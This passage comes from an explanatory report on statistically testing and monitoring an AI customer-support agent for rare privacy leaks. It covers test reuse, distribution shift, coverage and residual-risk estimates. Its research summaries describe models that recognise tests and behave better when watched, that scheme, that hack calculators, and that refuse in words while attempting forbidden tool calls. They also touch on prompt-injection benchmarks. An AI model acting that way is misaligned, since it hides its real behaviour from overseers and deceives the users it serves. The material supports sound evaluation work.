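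The owner can reuse a test set safely by limiting what the engineers learn from it. If they hear only "pass" or "fail", they will have received nine answers before the tenth attempt, and nine answers can form 2^9, or 512, different sequences. As long as the test set influences their work in no other way, those answers can result in at most 512 different tenth versions. The owner can protect against all of these by dividing the tenth alpha by 512, which raises the requirement from 7,693 clean conversations to 13,928. The same 13,928 scripts could serve all ten attempts, whereas ten fresh tests would need about 62,500 scripts in total. However, the agent has to run through all 13,928 on every attempt, so the owner saves only on writing scripts. If the engineers see which conversations failed, the number of possible answers becomes far too large for the correction to work.

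Other methods allow more feedback. The *reusable holdout*, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, places software between the analyst and the test data. When the analyst asks for an average, the software computes it on both the training data and the test data. If the two figures roughly agree, it returns the training figure, which reveals very little about the test data. If they differ, it returns the test figure with random noise added and counts the answer against a fixed limit. An analyst can ask a great many questions this way, as long as few of them expose a result that holds only in the training data.

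Blum and Hardt's *Ladder*, from the same year, protects the public rankings of machine-learning competitions. It shows a new score only if the entry beats the competitor's previous best by a set amount, and otherwise repeats the old score. This prevents competitors from exploiting tiny random differences in score by submitting hundreds of variations.

Both methods limit how much the test data can influence the next model, but they can't add situations missing from the data. Feng and colleagues point out that such methods cannot evaluate updates that use information nobody measured before. Similarly, the old conversations can't show whether the refund tool leaks, because nobody in them asked for an automatic refund. Added noise is also a much bigger problem when measuring rare harms than when measuring ordinary accuracy, since an error of half a percentage point is five times the owner's threshold.

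A team with a large archive can draw a new random sample from it for each test, as Wu and colleagues did with their images. They prove that this is valid even if earlier samples included some of the same items, provided that the team freezes the candidate before drawing. But the result applies only to the average over that archive. It does not guarantee performance with new customers, and an agent tuned to the archived conversations may do much worse on others.

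Reusing a test set does less damage in practice than the theory allows, at least in one well-studied case. Researchers had used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to compare image classifiers for about a decade. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure closely. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models kept almost the same order, and those with higher scores on the old test generally lost less. If years of reuse had caused the fall, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

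This is reassuring about broad comparisons of accuracy, but it may not apply to release tests for agents. Researchers working on ImageNet were mostly looking for designs that classify images better in general, whereas an engineer who sees a leaked address can fix just that case. Automatic search can also try far more changes against the same tasks than people can. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) cites an evaluation which found that automatic harness evolution can overfit severely and may do no better than giving the original agent more attempts at each task.

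The owner can get some of the benefits of reuse by keeping old conversations to check that past leaks have not returned. Engineers can study these as closely as they like. For the release decision, the owner should test on a set of new conversations that has been hidden from the engineers, use it only once, and then add it to the old collection.

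## When the system is used under conditions that differ from the test

Even a new, hidden set of test conversations reflects only the conditions under which the team built it. When the conditions of use differ, statisticians call this a *distribution shift*, and it can affect the support agent in several ways.

The mix of inputs can change. The agent described earlier, which leaks in 4% of merge requests and never elsewhere, has a harm rate of 0.02% when merge requests make up 1 in 200 test conversations. If the company then buys a competitor and many customers end up with two accounts, merge requests might rise to 1 in 20 conversations. The harm rate would then be 0.2%, twice the threshold, although the agent handles each request exactly as before.

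The same input to the same agent can also have different consequences. If the agent identifies callers by their phone numbers, it will start reading customers' orders to strangers as phone companies reassign the customers' old numbers.

The agent may attract new users who look for failures. A certain phrase might make the agent skip its identity check, but ordinary customers use it only once in a million conversations. If somebody posts the phrase online and it appears in 5,000 of the next month's million conversations, the harm rate rises from one in a million to 1 in 200. The owner can't predict this from records of past use, because attackers choose inputs that exploit the agent's weaknesses.

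The agent may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. If all the test accounts are named "Test Customer", the agent may check identities more carefully than it does with real callers.

### What a confidence bound leaves out

A confidence bound accounts only for sampling error, which arises because the test used these particular conversations rather than others it could have produced. More trials reduce only this error. Running 300,000 conversations without a failure would lower the upper bound to 0.001%, but it would not change how often phone companies reassign numbers.

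Kaur describes the extreme case, in which all the harm comes from inputs that almost never appear in the test but make up almost all of what users send. In that case, a test that finds no harm puts no upper limit on the harm rate in use. Setting a limit requires an assumption about how the test inputs relate to the inputs users send.

The simplest assumption is that the tested kinds of conversation cause harm as often in use as they did in the test. Let B be the upper bound on the harm rate for the tested kinds, and u the share of use that is of a kind never tested. In the worst case, every untested conversation causes harm, so

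harm rate in use ≤ (1 − u) × B + u

If B is 0.1% and u is 1%, the limit is 1.099%, or about 11,000 disclosures a month. Running more of the same tests cannot bring the limit below 1%. If the owner has good reason to believe that the untested kinds leak at most a tenth of the time, the limit falls to about 0.2%, which is still twice the threshold.

The owner can estimate u by reading a random sample of recent conversations and checking whether the test included each kind. To keep the total limit below 0.1%, the owner could aim for 0.05% on each part and allow a 2.5% chance of error in each. That takes 7,376 test conversations without a failure and 7,376 recent real ones, all of a tested kind. The result holds only if next month's customers resemble last month's.

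### Reweighting the test to match use

If the test includes every kind of conversation but in the wrong proportions, the owner can correct the results by *importance weighting*, which weights each test conversation by its kind's share of use divided by that kind's share of the test. Importance sampling uses the same weights, but here the owner applies them after the test to correct an unplanned mismatch.

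Suppose a hard class of requests makes up 1% of 10,000 test conversations but 10% of use. Each of the 100 hard conversations gets a weight of 10, and each of the other 9,900 gets a weight of 0.909. The usual formula for the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

10,000² / (100 × 10² + 9,900 × 0.909²) ≈ 5,500

The mismatch therefore reduces the effective size of the test by almost half, and for a rare harm the reduction can be much larger. If all 10,000 conversations were clean, treating them as 5,500 independent trials would give an upper bound of 0.054%. But 100 clean hard conversations are compatible with a leak rate of up to 2.95% in that class, which could contribute 0.295% to the overall rate if the class makes up 10% of use. About 1,000 clean trials drawn from real use would give the same bound. Another 900 clean hard conversations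 would reduce this limit to about 0.03%, so collecting the missing cases is usually better than reweighting the old ones.

Reweighting is impossible if a kind of conversation never appeared in the test, because calculating its weight would mean dividing by zero. It also can't correct for changed consequences, since the old results reflect what was harmful at the time of the test. The owner needs to know the mix of conversations in actual use, and a new product has no records of it. Even correct weights don't adjust for differences within a kind of conversation. For example, the merge requests that engineers wrote for the test may be much clearer than those that confused customers write.

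A related method, *weighted conformal prediction*, sets limits for individual cases. Suppose a monitoring program gives every conversation a risk score, and the team has scored 199 known disclosures. If the next disclosure comes from the same source, it has at most a 5% chance of scoring below the tenth-lowest of them, so the team can flag every conversation that scores at or above that level. If use differs from the sample, the method weights each known disclosure by how common its kind is in use relative to the sample. The new case also gets a weight, and if that weight alone exceeds 5% of the total, the program has to flag everything. The 5% limit holds on average over cases, and only if the weights are correct.

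An owner who doesn't know the weights can use a *worst-case bound*, which needs only a limit on the size of the shift. If no kind of conversation is more than three times as common in use as in the test, the harm rate can be at most three times as high. The owner then has to show a rate below 1 in 3,000 in the test, which takes 8,986 clean conversations instead of 2,995. This is a practical way to protect against moderate changes in the mix, but not against attackers, who may use a rare phrase thousands of times as often as ordinary customers do.

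### Benchmarks and ordinary conversations

Kaur compared two standard sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, both in their words (0.18 against 0.057) and in their meaning (0.19 against 0.055). Kaur measured similarity in meaning by comparing numerical summaries of the text produced by a language model.

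This is unsurprising, since the benchmarks consist of harmful requests and most chatbot users don't make any. But it does show that the failure rate on AdvBench doesn't estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. The comparison can't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks, which matter more for serious harms. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. Similar wording is also only an indirect guide to how a model will behave.

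### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A test can use the right requests and still measure the wrong behaviour. The agent might open another customer's account and then tell the caller that it can't share that customer's address. A test that checks only the reply would count this as a success.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (February 2026) studied this difference by giving six leading models simulated tools in six regulated fields, such as finance and pharmaceuticals. For each field, they wrote seven scenarios in which a user seeks forbidden data, and ran each scenario with three system prompts: one neutral, one stressing safety and one encouraging tool use. They also varied whether the request named a tool and whether software monitored or blocked forbidden calls, and ran every combination three times. With some legitimate requests added as a check, this produced 17,420 usable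 results. They used ordinary code, not a language model, to determine whether a tool call was forbidden.

Even with the safety prompt, the models refused in words while attempting a forbidden call in 219 of about 4,500 conversations. Depending on the model, a refusal in words ranged from a fairly good sign that it would not attempt such a call to an almost worthless one. With the safety prompt, between 1% and 31% of a model's refusals came with an attempted forbidden call. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 211 of its 266 refusals (79%).

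The prompt had a large effect on how often models avoided forbidden calls altogether. The gap between the best and worst prompts ranged from 21 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 57 for GPT-5.2. The effects ranged from 0.62 to 1.23 in Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions, where 0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 large. Cartagena and Teixeira compared every pair of prompts for each model, and 16 of the 18 comparisons remained significant after a Bonferroni correction.

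That correction accounts for the number of comparisons but not for repeated runs of the same scenario, which the significance test treated as independent. When the researchers kept only one run of each combination, 13 of the 16 results held up. Each model faced only 42 different scenarios, so the exact percentages are less certain than the thousands of runs suggest. The large differences between prompts are still hard to explain by chance.

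The model rankings are much less informative. With the neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of conversations and the other models in 21% to 33%. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of conversations. In conversations with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. The support agent has to open accounts to do its job, so a model that looks safe because it rarely uses tools may lose that advantage when it has to use them.

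The scoring was also strict. In most fields, any call to a tool that holds sensitive data counted as forbidden, even if the model looked at the data and then withheld it. For the support agent, opening a stranger's account may be a lesser harm than disclosing its contents, and the owner should count the two separately. With the neutral prompt, blocking forbidden calls reduced the share of conversations in which personal data reached the user by 6 to 31 percentage points. Attempts at forbidden calls did not detectably fall, though the experiment would probably have missed a fall of less than about 10 points.

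### When the system recognises the test

Suppose the agent leaks in 1 in 100 real conversations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99 in 100 test conversations. Its harm rate in testing is then 1 in 10,000, so it usually passes the test of 2,995 clean conversations and almost always passes the larger test that allows three disclosures. Both tests correctly measure the harm rate in testing, but that is a hundredth of the rate in real use, so adding trials only makes the owner more confident in the wrong rate.

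An agent can behave differently in tests only if it can tell them from real use and acts on the difference. There is better evidence that agents can tell the difference than that they act on it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test (413 did) or from real use (333 did). Each model's score was the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial developer's family the newest model scored highest.

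Some of this may reflect the transcripts' style. The identity of the model that wrote a real transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the answers, and every model judged transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use. Li and colleagues adjust for this only partly because some of their groups of transcripts are small. They also asked the models directly, but a model that can answer the question when asked may never think of it during a test.

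A model's internal activity can reflect whether a prompt comes from a test or from deployment, even when its output doesn't mention the difference. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models could separate the two kinds of prompt in every model, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale.

The evidence on how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour is mixed. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests for *scheming*, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. OpenAI developed the tests with Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, and they found behaviour consistent with scheming in frontier models. In tests of this type, reasoning about being tested can make covert actions less common, and removing that reasoning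 can make them more common, according to a summary in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026). Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a joint post from Apollo Research and OpenAI, also say that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

However, some evidence suggests that large changes in behaviour are not universal. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests under different beliefs about their situation. It also cites a 2026 finding that a model's stated suspicion of being tested has little effect on its behaviour. These results are less reassuring for rare harms, because a gap of 1 percentage point would be ten times the owner's threshold.

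Part of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, argues that benchmark-based safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of evaluation awareness they measure. Recognising a test when asked, mentioning it unprompted and behaving differently because of it are separate things, and only the change in behaviour makes the measured harm rate wrong.

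Developers often count how many replies mention a test, because this is easy to measure. Li and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that this share rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such figures are more useful when compared with the same measure for real traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds that Beam's replies mentioned a suspicion of being tested about as often in safety tests as in ordinary use, except in a jailbreak test. The report adds that the absence of such mentions is not evidence that a model is unaware of being tested.

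The owner can check for an effect on behaviour by running the same conversations twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with realistic names, accounts and spelling mistakes. A higher leak rate in the realistic version would show that the original test was too easy. Equal rates would show only that those particular signs made no difference, since the agent might be reacting to something both versions share.

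### Testing on real conversations

Replaying real conversations removes many of the signs of a test and keeps the right mix of requests. OpenAI researchers tried this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*:

1. They drew a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. They had the new model write the next reply.
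3. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, which gave a forecast of how often each would occur in use.
4. After the release, they applied the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compared the results with the forecast.

Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of prompts that had caused problems before. Under this method, the new models showed signs of thinking they were being tested about as often as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

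The forecasts correlated strongly with the real rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are many times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the method was more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model for 11 of the 20 kinds, and its average score was no better. Where the rate had changed by at least half, the method was more accurate in 8 of 11 cases. The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real results, though they had updated the method after the model's release.

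The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned a form of cheating called calculator hacking. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product, not to changes in what users asked. If the simulated software had matched the product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

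An owner who expects errors of up to a factor of five needs a forecast below 1 in 5,000 to be reasonably sure of staying below 1 in 1,000. An error like the one for calculator hacking would require a forecast below 1 in 21,000. The support agent may be harder to simulate than a chatbot, because a replay has to reproduce the customer accounts as they were at the time. The method also generates only one reply per conversation, so it would miss a leak that develops over several messages. OpenAI's sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not let the company use their data. Outside researchers can use public collections of conversations instead, but these gave weaker forecasts in OpenAI's experiments.

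The owner can also release the agent to a small share of customers first. One percent of the traffic would provide 2,995 conversations in about nine days, with real accounts and nothing to mark them as a test. But an agent that leaks in 1 conversation in 100 would harm about three of those customers every day until somebody noticed. A small, early group may also contain none of the attackers who arrive later.

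### Detecting a rise after release

After release, the owner wants to notice quickly if the harm rate goes up. The *cumulative sum chart*, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed for factory inspection in 1954, adapts the sequential probability ratio test for this purpose. Suppose the normal rate is 1 disclosure in 10,000 conversations, and the owner wants to detect a rise to 1 in 1,000. For these two rates, the chart keeps a score that rises by 2,557 points with every disclosure and falls by 1 with every clean conversation. The score never goes below zero, so a long safe period can't delay detection of a later rise.

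The owner raises an alarm when the score reaches a chosen level. The next table gives averages for three levels, with the score starting at zero.

| Alarm level | Conversations before a false alarm at the normal rate | Conversations before the alarm at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,114 points | 380,000 | 3,400 |
| 7,671 points | 3.3 million | 4,900 |
| 10,228 points | 31 million | 6,500 |

Avoiding false alarms delays detection surprisingly little. The highest level gives about one false alarm every two and a half years if the owner checks all one million conversations each month, and it still detects the rise in less than five hours.

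These figures assume that somebody finds every disclosure immediately. If staff can read only 500 randomly chosen conversations a day, the lowest level is more suitable. It gives a false alarm about once in two years, but it takes about seven days to detect the rise, and the agent makes about 225 disclosures in that time. If the readers miss half the disclosures in the conversations they read, detection takes 19 days and the agent makes more than 600 disclosures. An owner who relies on customers to complain may wait much longer, because many people never learn that a stranger heard their address.

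Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, identify missing outcomes as a major barrier. Their NIST report draws on three workshops and 87 papers. According to one of those papers, correct labels for real cases are often late, costly or unavailable. Without labels, the owner can still watch the inputs. A rise in merge requests from 1 conversation in 200 to 1 in 20 would be obvious within hours, before anyone had checked a reply. But the owner couldn't tell from the requests that a phone number now belongs to somebody else.

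### Approving updates while conditions change

The approval policies that Feng and colleagues simulated for medical software assume the patient population stays the same. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, drops this assumption. At each step, the developer may propose a new model, and a new batch of cases with known outcomes arrives. The method runs several approval strategies side by side. One accepts nearly every update, another requires a statistical test, and another never uses a model. After each batch, the method gives more weight to the strategies that have recently done well.

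The strategy that never uses a model limits losses when the models fail. The software can decline to make a prediction, which incurs a fixed penalty, and leave the case to a doctor. The support agent could pass a conversation to a member of staff in the same way. If conditions change so much that no model is reliable, the method learns to decline more often. Feng proves that the expected loss, averaged over all periods, stays below the penalty for declining plus a chosen margin, provided that conditions change by no more than a known amount from one period to the next.

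Feng tested the method in four simulated settings, two with stable populations and two with changing ones. Repeated statistical tests worked well when the population was stable but badly when it shifted each time the test approved an update. The fullest version of the method, which chose among 12 strategies, matched or beat the best of the four fixed strategies in every setting.

The results on real data were less dramatic. In hospital records from 2009 to 2019, a model that predicted deaths in intensive care slowly became less accurate, as its loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Feng's method kept the average loss at about 0.08. Accepting every update did slightly better, at 0.075, though nobody could have known beforehand that this would be safe. On ten years of Yelp reviews, repeated tests did best and Feng's method did nearly as well.

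The guarantee covers only the average over time, so several good months can make up for one very bad one. In the simulations, the margin was 60% of the penalty for declining, which would be too loose for many safety decisions. The method also needs correct outcomes for a random sample in every period. The simulations used 75 cases at a time, and an agent that discloses at the owner's threshold rate would do so in only about 7% of batches that small. For rare harms, the owner would need far larger batches or would need to track a more common warning sign, such as opening the wrong account.

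### What to do when the alarm sounds

Rao and colleagues report that practitioners lack agreed methods for setting a normal level of performance and for deciding how large a departure from it should trigger action. Some of their sources also warn that a system may behave better when it detects monitoring, which would make monitoring after release unreliable for the same reason as testing before release. NIST lists how often to monitor as an open question. The report collects the views of practitioners and researchers, so it shows which problems they face but not how common each one is or which solutions work.

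Some workshop participants said it was unclear what to do once monitoring found something unusual. The support agent's owner can settle this before release by adding to the written plan the alarm level, the number of conversations to read each day, and the response to an alarm. Going back to the previous version is a sensible first response if the refund tool caused the rise. It won't help if phone companies have reassigned customers' numbers, because the old version would also read out customers' orders to the strangers who now have those numbers. Then the owner has to change how the agent identifies callers and test it again.

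## How much of the system's possible behaviour the tests cover

When the owner tests the agent again, the team has to choose which situations to include because it can't test them all. Suppose the team describes each conversation by 12 features, such as the kind of request, the customer's language and the state of the account, and each feature has four settings. That gives 4^12, or 16,777,216, combinations. Trying each combination once at $5 per trial would cost about $84 million, and a single trial would still usually miss a leak that occurs in only 1% of conversations with that combination.

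Testers of ordinary software often settle for covering every pair of settings. The 12 features form 66 pairs, each with 16 combinations of settings, for a total of 1,056 pairs of settings. Each conversation includes 66 of these, so fewer than 30 carefully designed conversations can include them all. In 2004, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo reported that failures in several kinds of conventional software came from combinations of relatively few conditions. They argued that testing all such small combinations can be almost as good as exhaustive testing if each variable has few possible values and the software's behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. A support agent meets neither condition, because customers can write anything and each reply depends on the whole conversation so far.

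A language model's replies are also partly random. If a certain pair of settings makes the agent leak 10% of the time, one conversation with that pair has a 90% chance of showing no leak. The team needs 29 conversations with the pair for a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak, so it would have to run a 28-conversation design 29 times, for a total of 812 conversations.

### Coverage depends on the list

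*Coverage* is the share of a defined set of inputs, situations or behaviours that the tests exercise, so the same tests can have very different coverage of different sets. A design of 28 conversations that includes every pair of settings covers 100% of pairs, but at most 44% of the 14,080 combinations of three settings and about 0.0002% of the combinations of settings for all 12 features. If nobody thought to include reassigned phone numbers among those features, the tests will miss the fault and all three figures will be unchanged.

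The most familiar coverage measure in software engineering is code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing. It is useful for the software around the model, such as the check that restricts the refund tool, because a test that never runs that check can't reveal a fault in it. It is less useful for the model itself, because nearly the same code runs for every reply and the weights determine what the reply contains.

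*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed *neuron coverage* for this reason. It is the share of a neural network's neurons, the small computing units that make up the network, whose output exceeds a chosen level for at least one test input. The 10,000 test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, together covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three different networks. A standard test set for detecting malware covered 100%. *DeepXplore* concludes that neuron coverage measures a test's thoroughness much better than code coverage does.

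Researchers then developed finer versions of the measure. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes some that divide each neuron's normal output range into sections and count the sections the tests reach, and others that count outputs outside that range. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) adds measures that count pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers.

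A higher coverage score is useful only if tests that score higher find more failures. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues reported that when they generated test inputs to increase neuron coverage, the tests found fewer defects and the inputs looked less natural. The owner therefore has little reason to treat neuron coverage as evidence about leaks.

Teams can also measure how similar their test prompts are to one another or to real users' prompts, as Kaur did with benchmarks and ordinary chatbot conversations. But similarity doesn't reliably show whether two prompts test for the same fault. "Refund this to my new card" and "Refund this to my old card" are nearly identical but may depend on different checks. Two requests with no words in common may both succeed because the same identity check is missing.

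### Benchmarks on a map of attacks

A *hazard taxonomy*, a structured list of harms or attacks, is closer to what the owner needs to know. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) used one to audit six public benchmarks of attacks on language models. They had a language model extract attacks from 932 research papers, merged 6,366 mentions into 2,521 distinct attacks, and sorted these into 507 types. They then placed each type in a grid of 24 cells. The four rows are the attacker's possible goals: harmful replies, misuse of the system's tools, theft of information, or disruption of the service. The six columns are the kinds of defence that attacks get around.

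Iyer and colleagues read the benchmarks' documentation to work out which cells each one tests. HarmBench covers four cells in the row for harmful replies, two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether agents obey instructions hidden in outside data, and both cover the same two cells, one for tool misuse and one for theft of information. Together these three main benchmarks cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 25%, and the other three benchmarks add none. Only HarmBench shares no cells with the other two main benchmarks, although the paper states that none of the three overlap.

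The benchmarks cover about 80% of the grid if each cell is weighted by its number of attack types, because they concentrate on the cells that researchers have studied most. Iyer and colleagues prefer the figure of 25%, which weights all cells equally, because research attention is a poor guide to danger. But equal weighting counts a cell with one known attack type as much as a cell with 125. Neither figure is the probability that a real attack would fall in a tested cell.

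The row for theft of information matters most for the support agent. All 35 types of attack that the taxonomy lists there are in cells that none of the six benchmarks covers. InjecAgent and AgentDojo do cover one cell in that row, but it contains none of the taxonomy's 507 types, probably because the taxonomy classifies those attacks as tool misuse. The agent could therefore do well on all six benchmarks without facing any of the 35 types.

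Some empty cells are not gaps for this owner. For example, no benchmark covers attacks on a model's internals, but a customer can't carry out the ones that require changing the model's internal activity as it runs. The cell boundaries are also uncertain. When a second language model re-sorted 200 of the attacks, it put 94.5% of them in the same row but only 80.5% in the same cell.

### An audit of tests for tool use

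Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, looked for unsafe tool use that existing benchmarks miss. They consider similar meaning an unreliable sign that two cases share a fault, so they count a case as new only if preventing it takes a new safety rule. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model lists sequences of tool calls that are possible in an environment, such as an email account, and ways in which each could go wrong. It turns these into 500 test cases with varied users and requests.
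2. For each case in an existing benchmark, a language model writes a specific rule that would prevent the unsafe behaviour. The researchers reduce these to a short list that makes the agent safe on all the benchmark's cases.
3. They add the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and rerun the new cases. Any case that is still unsafe after the last rule is *uncovered*.

In one uncovered case, the agent replied to the right invoice but took the payment link from a different, forwarded email.

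Chen and colleagues applied the method to four environments from each of three benchmarks. For three inexpensive models, the share of uncovered cases ranged from 5.6% to 78.0% across models and environments. They then tested five stronger models in five environments. GPT-5 had the lowest rates of these, from 6.6% to 13.4%, so the headline finding of "more than 20%" does not hold in every case.

The result depends on the agent as well as the benchmark. In the same email environment, 9.8% of the new cases were uncovered for GPT-5 and 45% for Qwen3-32B, an open model, probably because a more capable model can apply a rule to situations the rule doesn't mention. The language model that judged safety was right about 91.5% of the time, so its mistakes may account for some of the lowest rates. The researchers also designed the cases to provoke failures, so a rate of 10% among them does not mean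 10% of ordinary tasks go wrong. The audit is still good evidence that these benchmarks leave many kinds of unsafe tool use untested.

When Chen and colleagues increased the number of test cases in two environments, the uncovered rate rose at first and then levelled off. Testers often take such a plateau as a sign that they have found nearly everything. They can also estimate how much remains.

### Learning from what appeared only once

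*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) uses a method from ecology to estimate the *discovery probability*, the probability that the next test shows a kind of behaviour not yet seen. An ecologist who catches insects in a forest can't list the species that never turned up, but if many species turned up only once, there are probably many more still to find. Böhme treats each test as a caught insect and each kind of behaviour as a species.

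Let p_i be the probability that a conversation shows behaviour i, and suppose that each conversation shows exactly one behaviour. After n independent conversations, behaviour i is still unseen with probability (1 − p_i)^n. The expected discovery probability is therefore the sum, over all behaviours, of

p_i × (1 − p_i)^n

The expected number of behaviours seen exactly once is the sum of

n × p_i × (1 − p_i)^(n − 1)

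Dividing this number by n gives the expected discovery probability after n − 1 conversations, which is almost the same as after n. This leads to the *Good-Turing estimate*, named after the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

discovery probability ≈ behaviours seen exactly once / number of tests

The formula also has an intuitive explanation. Whichever conversation came last, its behaviour would have been new only if that behaviour appeared just once in the tests.

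If 25 behaviours each appear exactly once in 10,000 test conversations, the estimated discovery probability is 0.25%. This is the chance that the next conversation will show a behaviour not seen in testing. If real customers' conversations resemble the test conversations, about 2,500 of next month's million will show such a behaviour. If another 10 behaviours appeared exactly twice in the test, an approximate 95% upper limit on the discovery probability, allowing for sampling error, is 0.36%.

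The same counts give a rough estimate of how many kinds of behaviour remain unseen. Böhme uses a formula from ecology, which for large tests is close to f1²/(2 × f2), where f1 is the number of kinds seen once and f2 the number seen twice. Here it gives 625/20, or about 31. If the tests have shown 180 kinds in all, they have covered about 85% of the kinds, but those kinds make up 99.75% of conversations. A team can truthfully report its coverage as 85%, counting every kind equally, or as 99.75%, weighting each kind by how often it occurs.

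Böhme tested the method on *fuzzers*, programs that automatically generate huge numbers of test inputs. In one example, a fuzzer tested an image-processing library for a week. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 of the paths it had found through the program had occurred only once, so the estimated discovery probability was about 7 in a million. Twelve hours later, after a total of 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had occurred only once, and the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. Estimates based on the time since the last discovery, which testers might otherwise use, were far less stable and could change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds.

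### When no failure has appeared

The fuzzer found no crashes that week. Böhme counts a behaviour that ends in failure as a separate kind, so the first failure would be a new kind of behaviour. The probability that the next test fails therefore can't exceed the discovery probability.

For a harm the owner has already defined, the Good-Turing estimate gives a weaker limit than the ordinary zero-failure formula. If none of the 10,000 conversations contained a disclosure, the formula gives a 95% upper bound of 0.03%, compared with the Good-Turing estimate of 0.25%. But the Good-Turing estimate also includes behaviours nobody has classified as harmful or harmless. The owner can have someone read the 25 conversations whose behaviour appeared only once, which would take an afternoon.

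If every behaviour had appeared at least twice, the formula would give 0%, but some behaviours might still remain unseen. Similarly, a confidence interval based on the central limit theorem has zero width when a test finds no failures, even though the true failure rate may be above zero.

The answer also depends on how finely the team sorts the conversations. The next table gives possible results for the same 10,000 conversations.

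| How the team sorts the conversations | Kinds seen exactly once | Estimated discovery probability |
|---|---|---|
| By type of request | 0 | 0% |
| By sequence of tool calls | 25 | 0.25% |
| By exact wording of the replies | 9,800 | 98% |

It is useful to group behaviours by how the team would handle them. In their work on unknown unknowns, Li and colleagues had a language model group failures by whether the same measure would fix them. They also let one session contain several kinds of failure, a case the standard Good-Turing estimate does not directly cover, and calculated an upper limit that stays valid even if the tester checks it after every session. This limit held at least 95% of the time in their experiments. Limits based on the Good-Turing estimate held every time, which suggests that they were higher than necessary.

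A conversation can show several behaviours, so *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) distinguishes the probability that the next test shows anything new from the expected number of new behaviours it shows. If the 25 behaviours seen once all occurred in the same 10 conversations, the expected number would still be 0.0025 per conversation, but only about 0.1% of conversations would show something new.

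### What upsets the estimate

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the tests are independent draws from one unchanging source. It describes only what that source can produce, so if the test scripts never mention refunds, the estimate leaves out everything that could happen in a refund. In *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme adds that any guarantee covers only failures that the checking software can recognise. If the software checks for names and addresses but not order numbers, it will not flag a reply that reveals an order number.

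Some computer scientists have objected to drawing any conclusion about untested cases. John Rushby argued in 1992 that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour varies smoothly, whereas software can behave very differently on two nearly identical inputs. Böhme's answer is that the estimate relies on random sampling rather than smoothness, and a fault that almost no input triggers adds almost nothing to the discovery probability. Hamlet and Taylor objected that no number of passed tests justifies confidence that a program has no faults. That is correct, but an owner who only needs to know how often the agent will fail doesn't have to show that it has no faults.

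Adaptive testing, in which earlier results guide what to try next, is a bigger problem in practice, and both fuzzers and red-teamers work this way. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) point out that the probability of finding a specific error then rises over time, and they propose estimates that allow for this. The ordinary estimate can be too low because it gives early, poorly aimed tests as much weight as later ones. In the image-library example, the fuzzer had run 70.5% of the program's statements after 10 minutes, and a related formula predicted that it would reach 71.7% by 15 minutes. It actually reached 83.3%, because it had suddenly got into new parts of the program. Forecasts made after the first hour were all within one percentage point of the actual figure.

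Modifying the agent breaks the assumption that the source is unchanging. The 25 behaviours seen once came from the old agent, so the team has to run new tests and count again.

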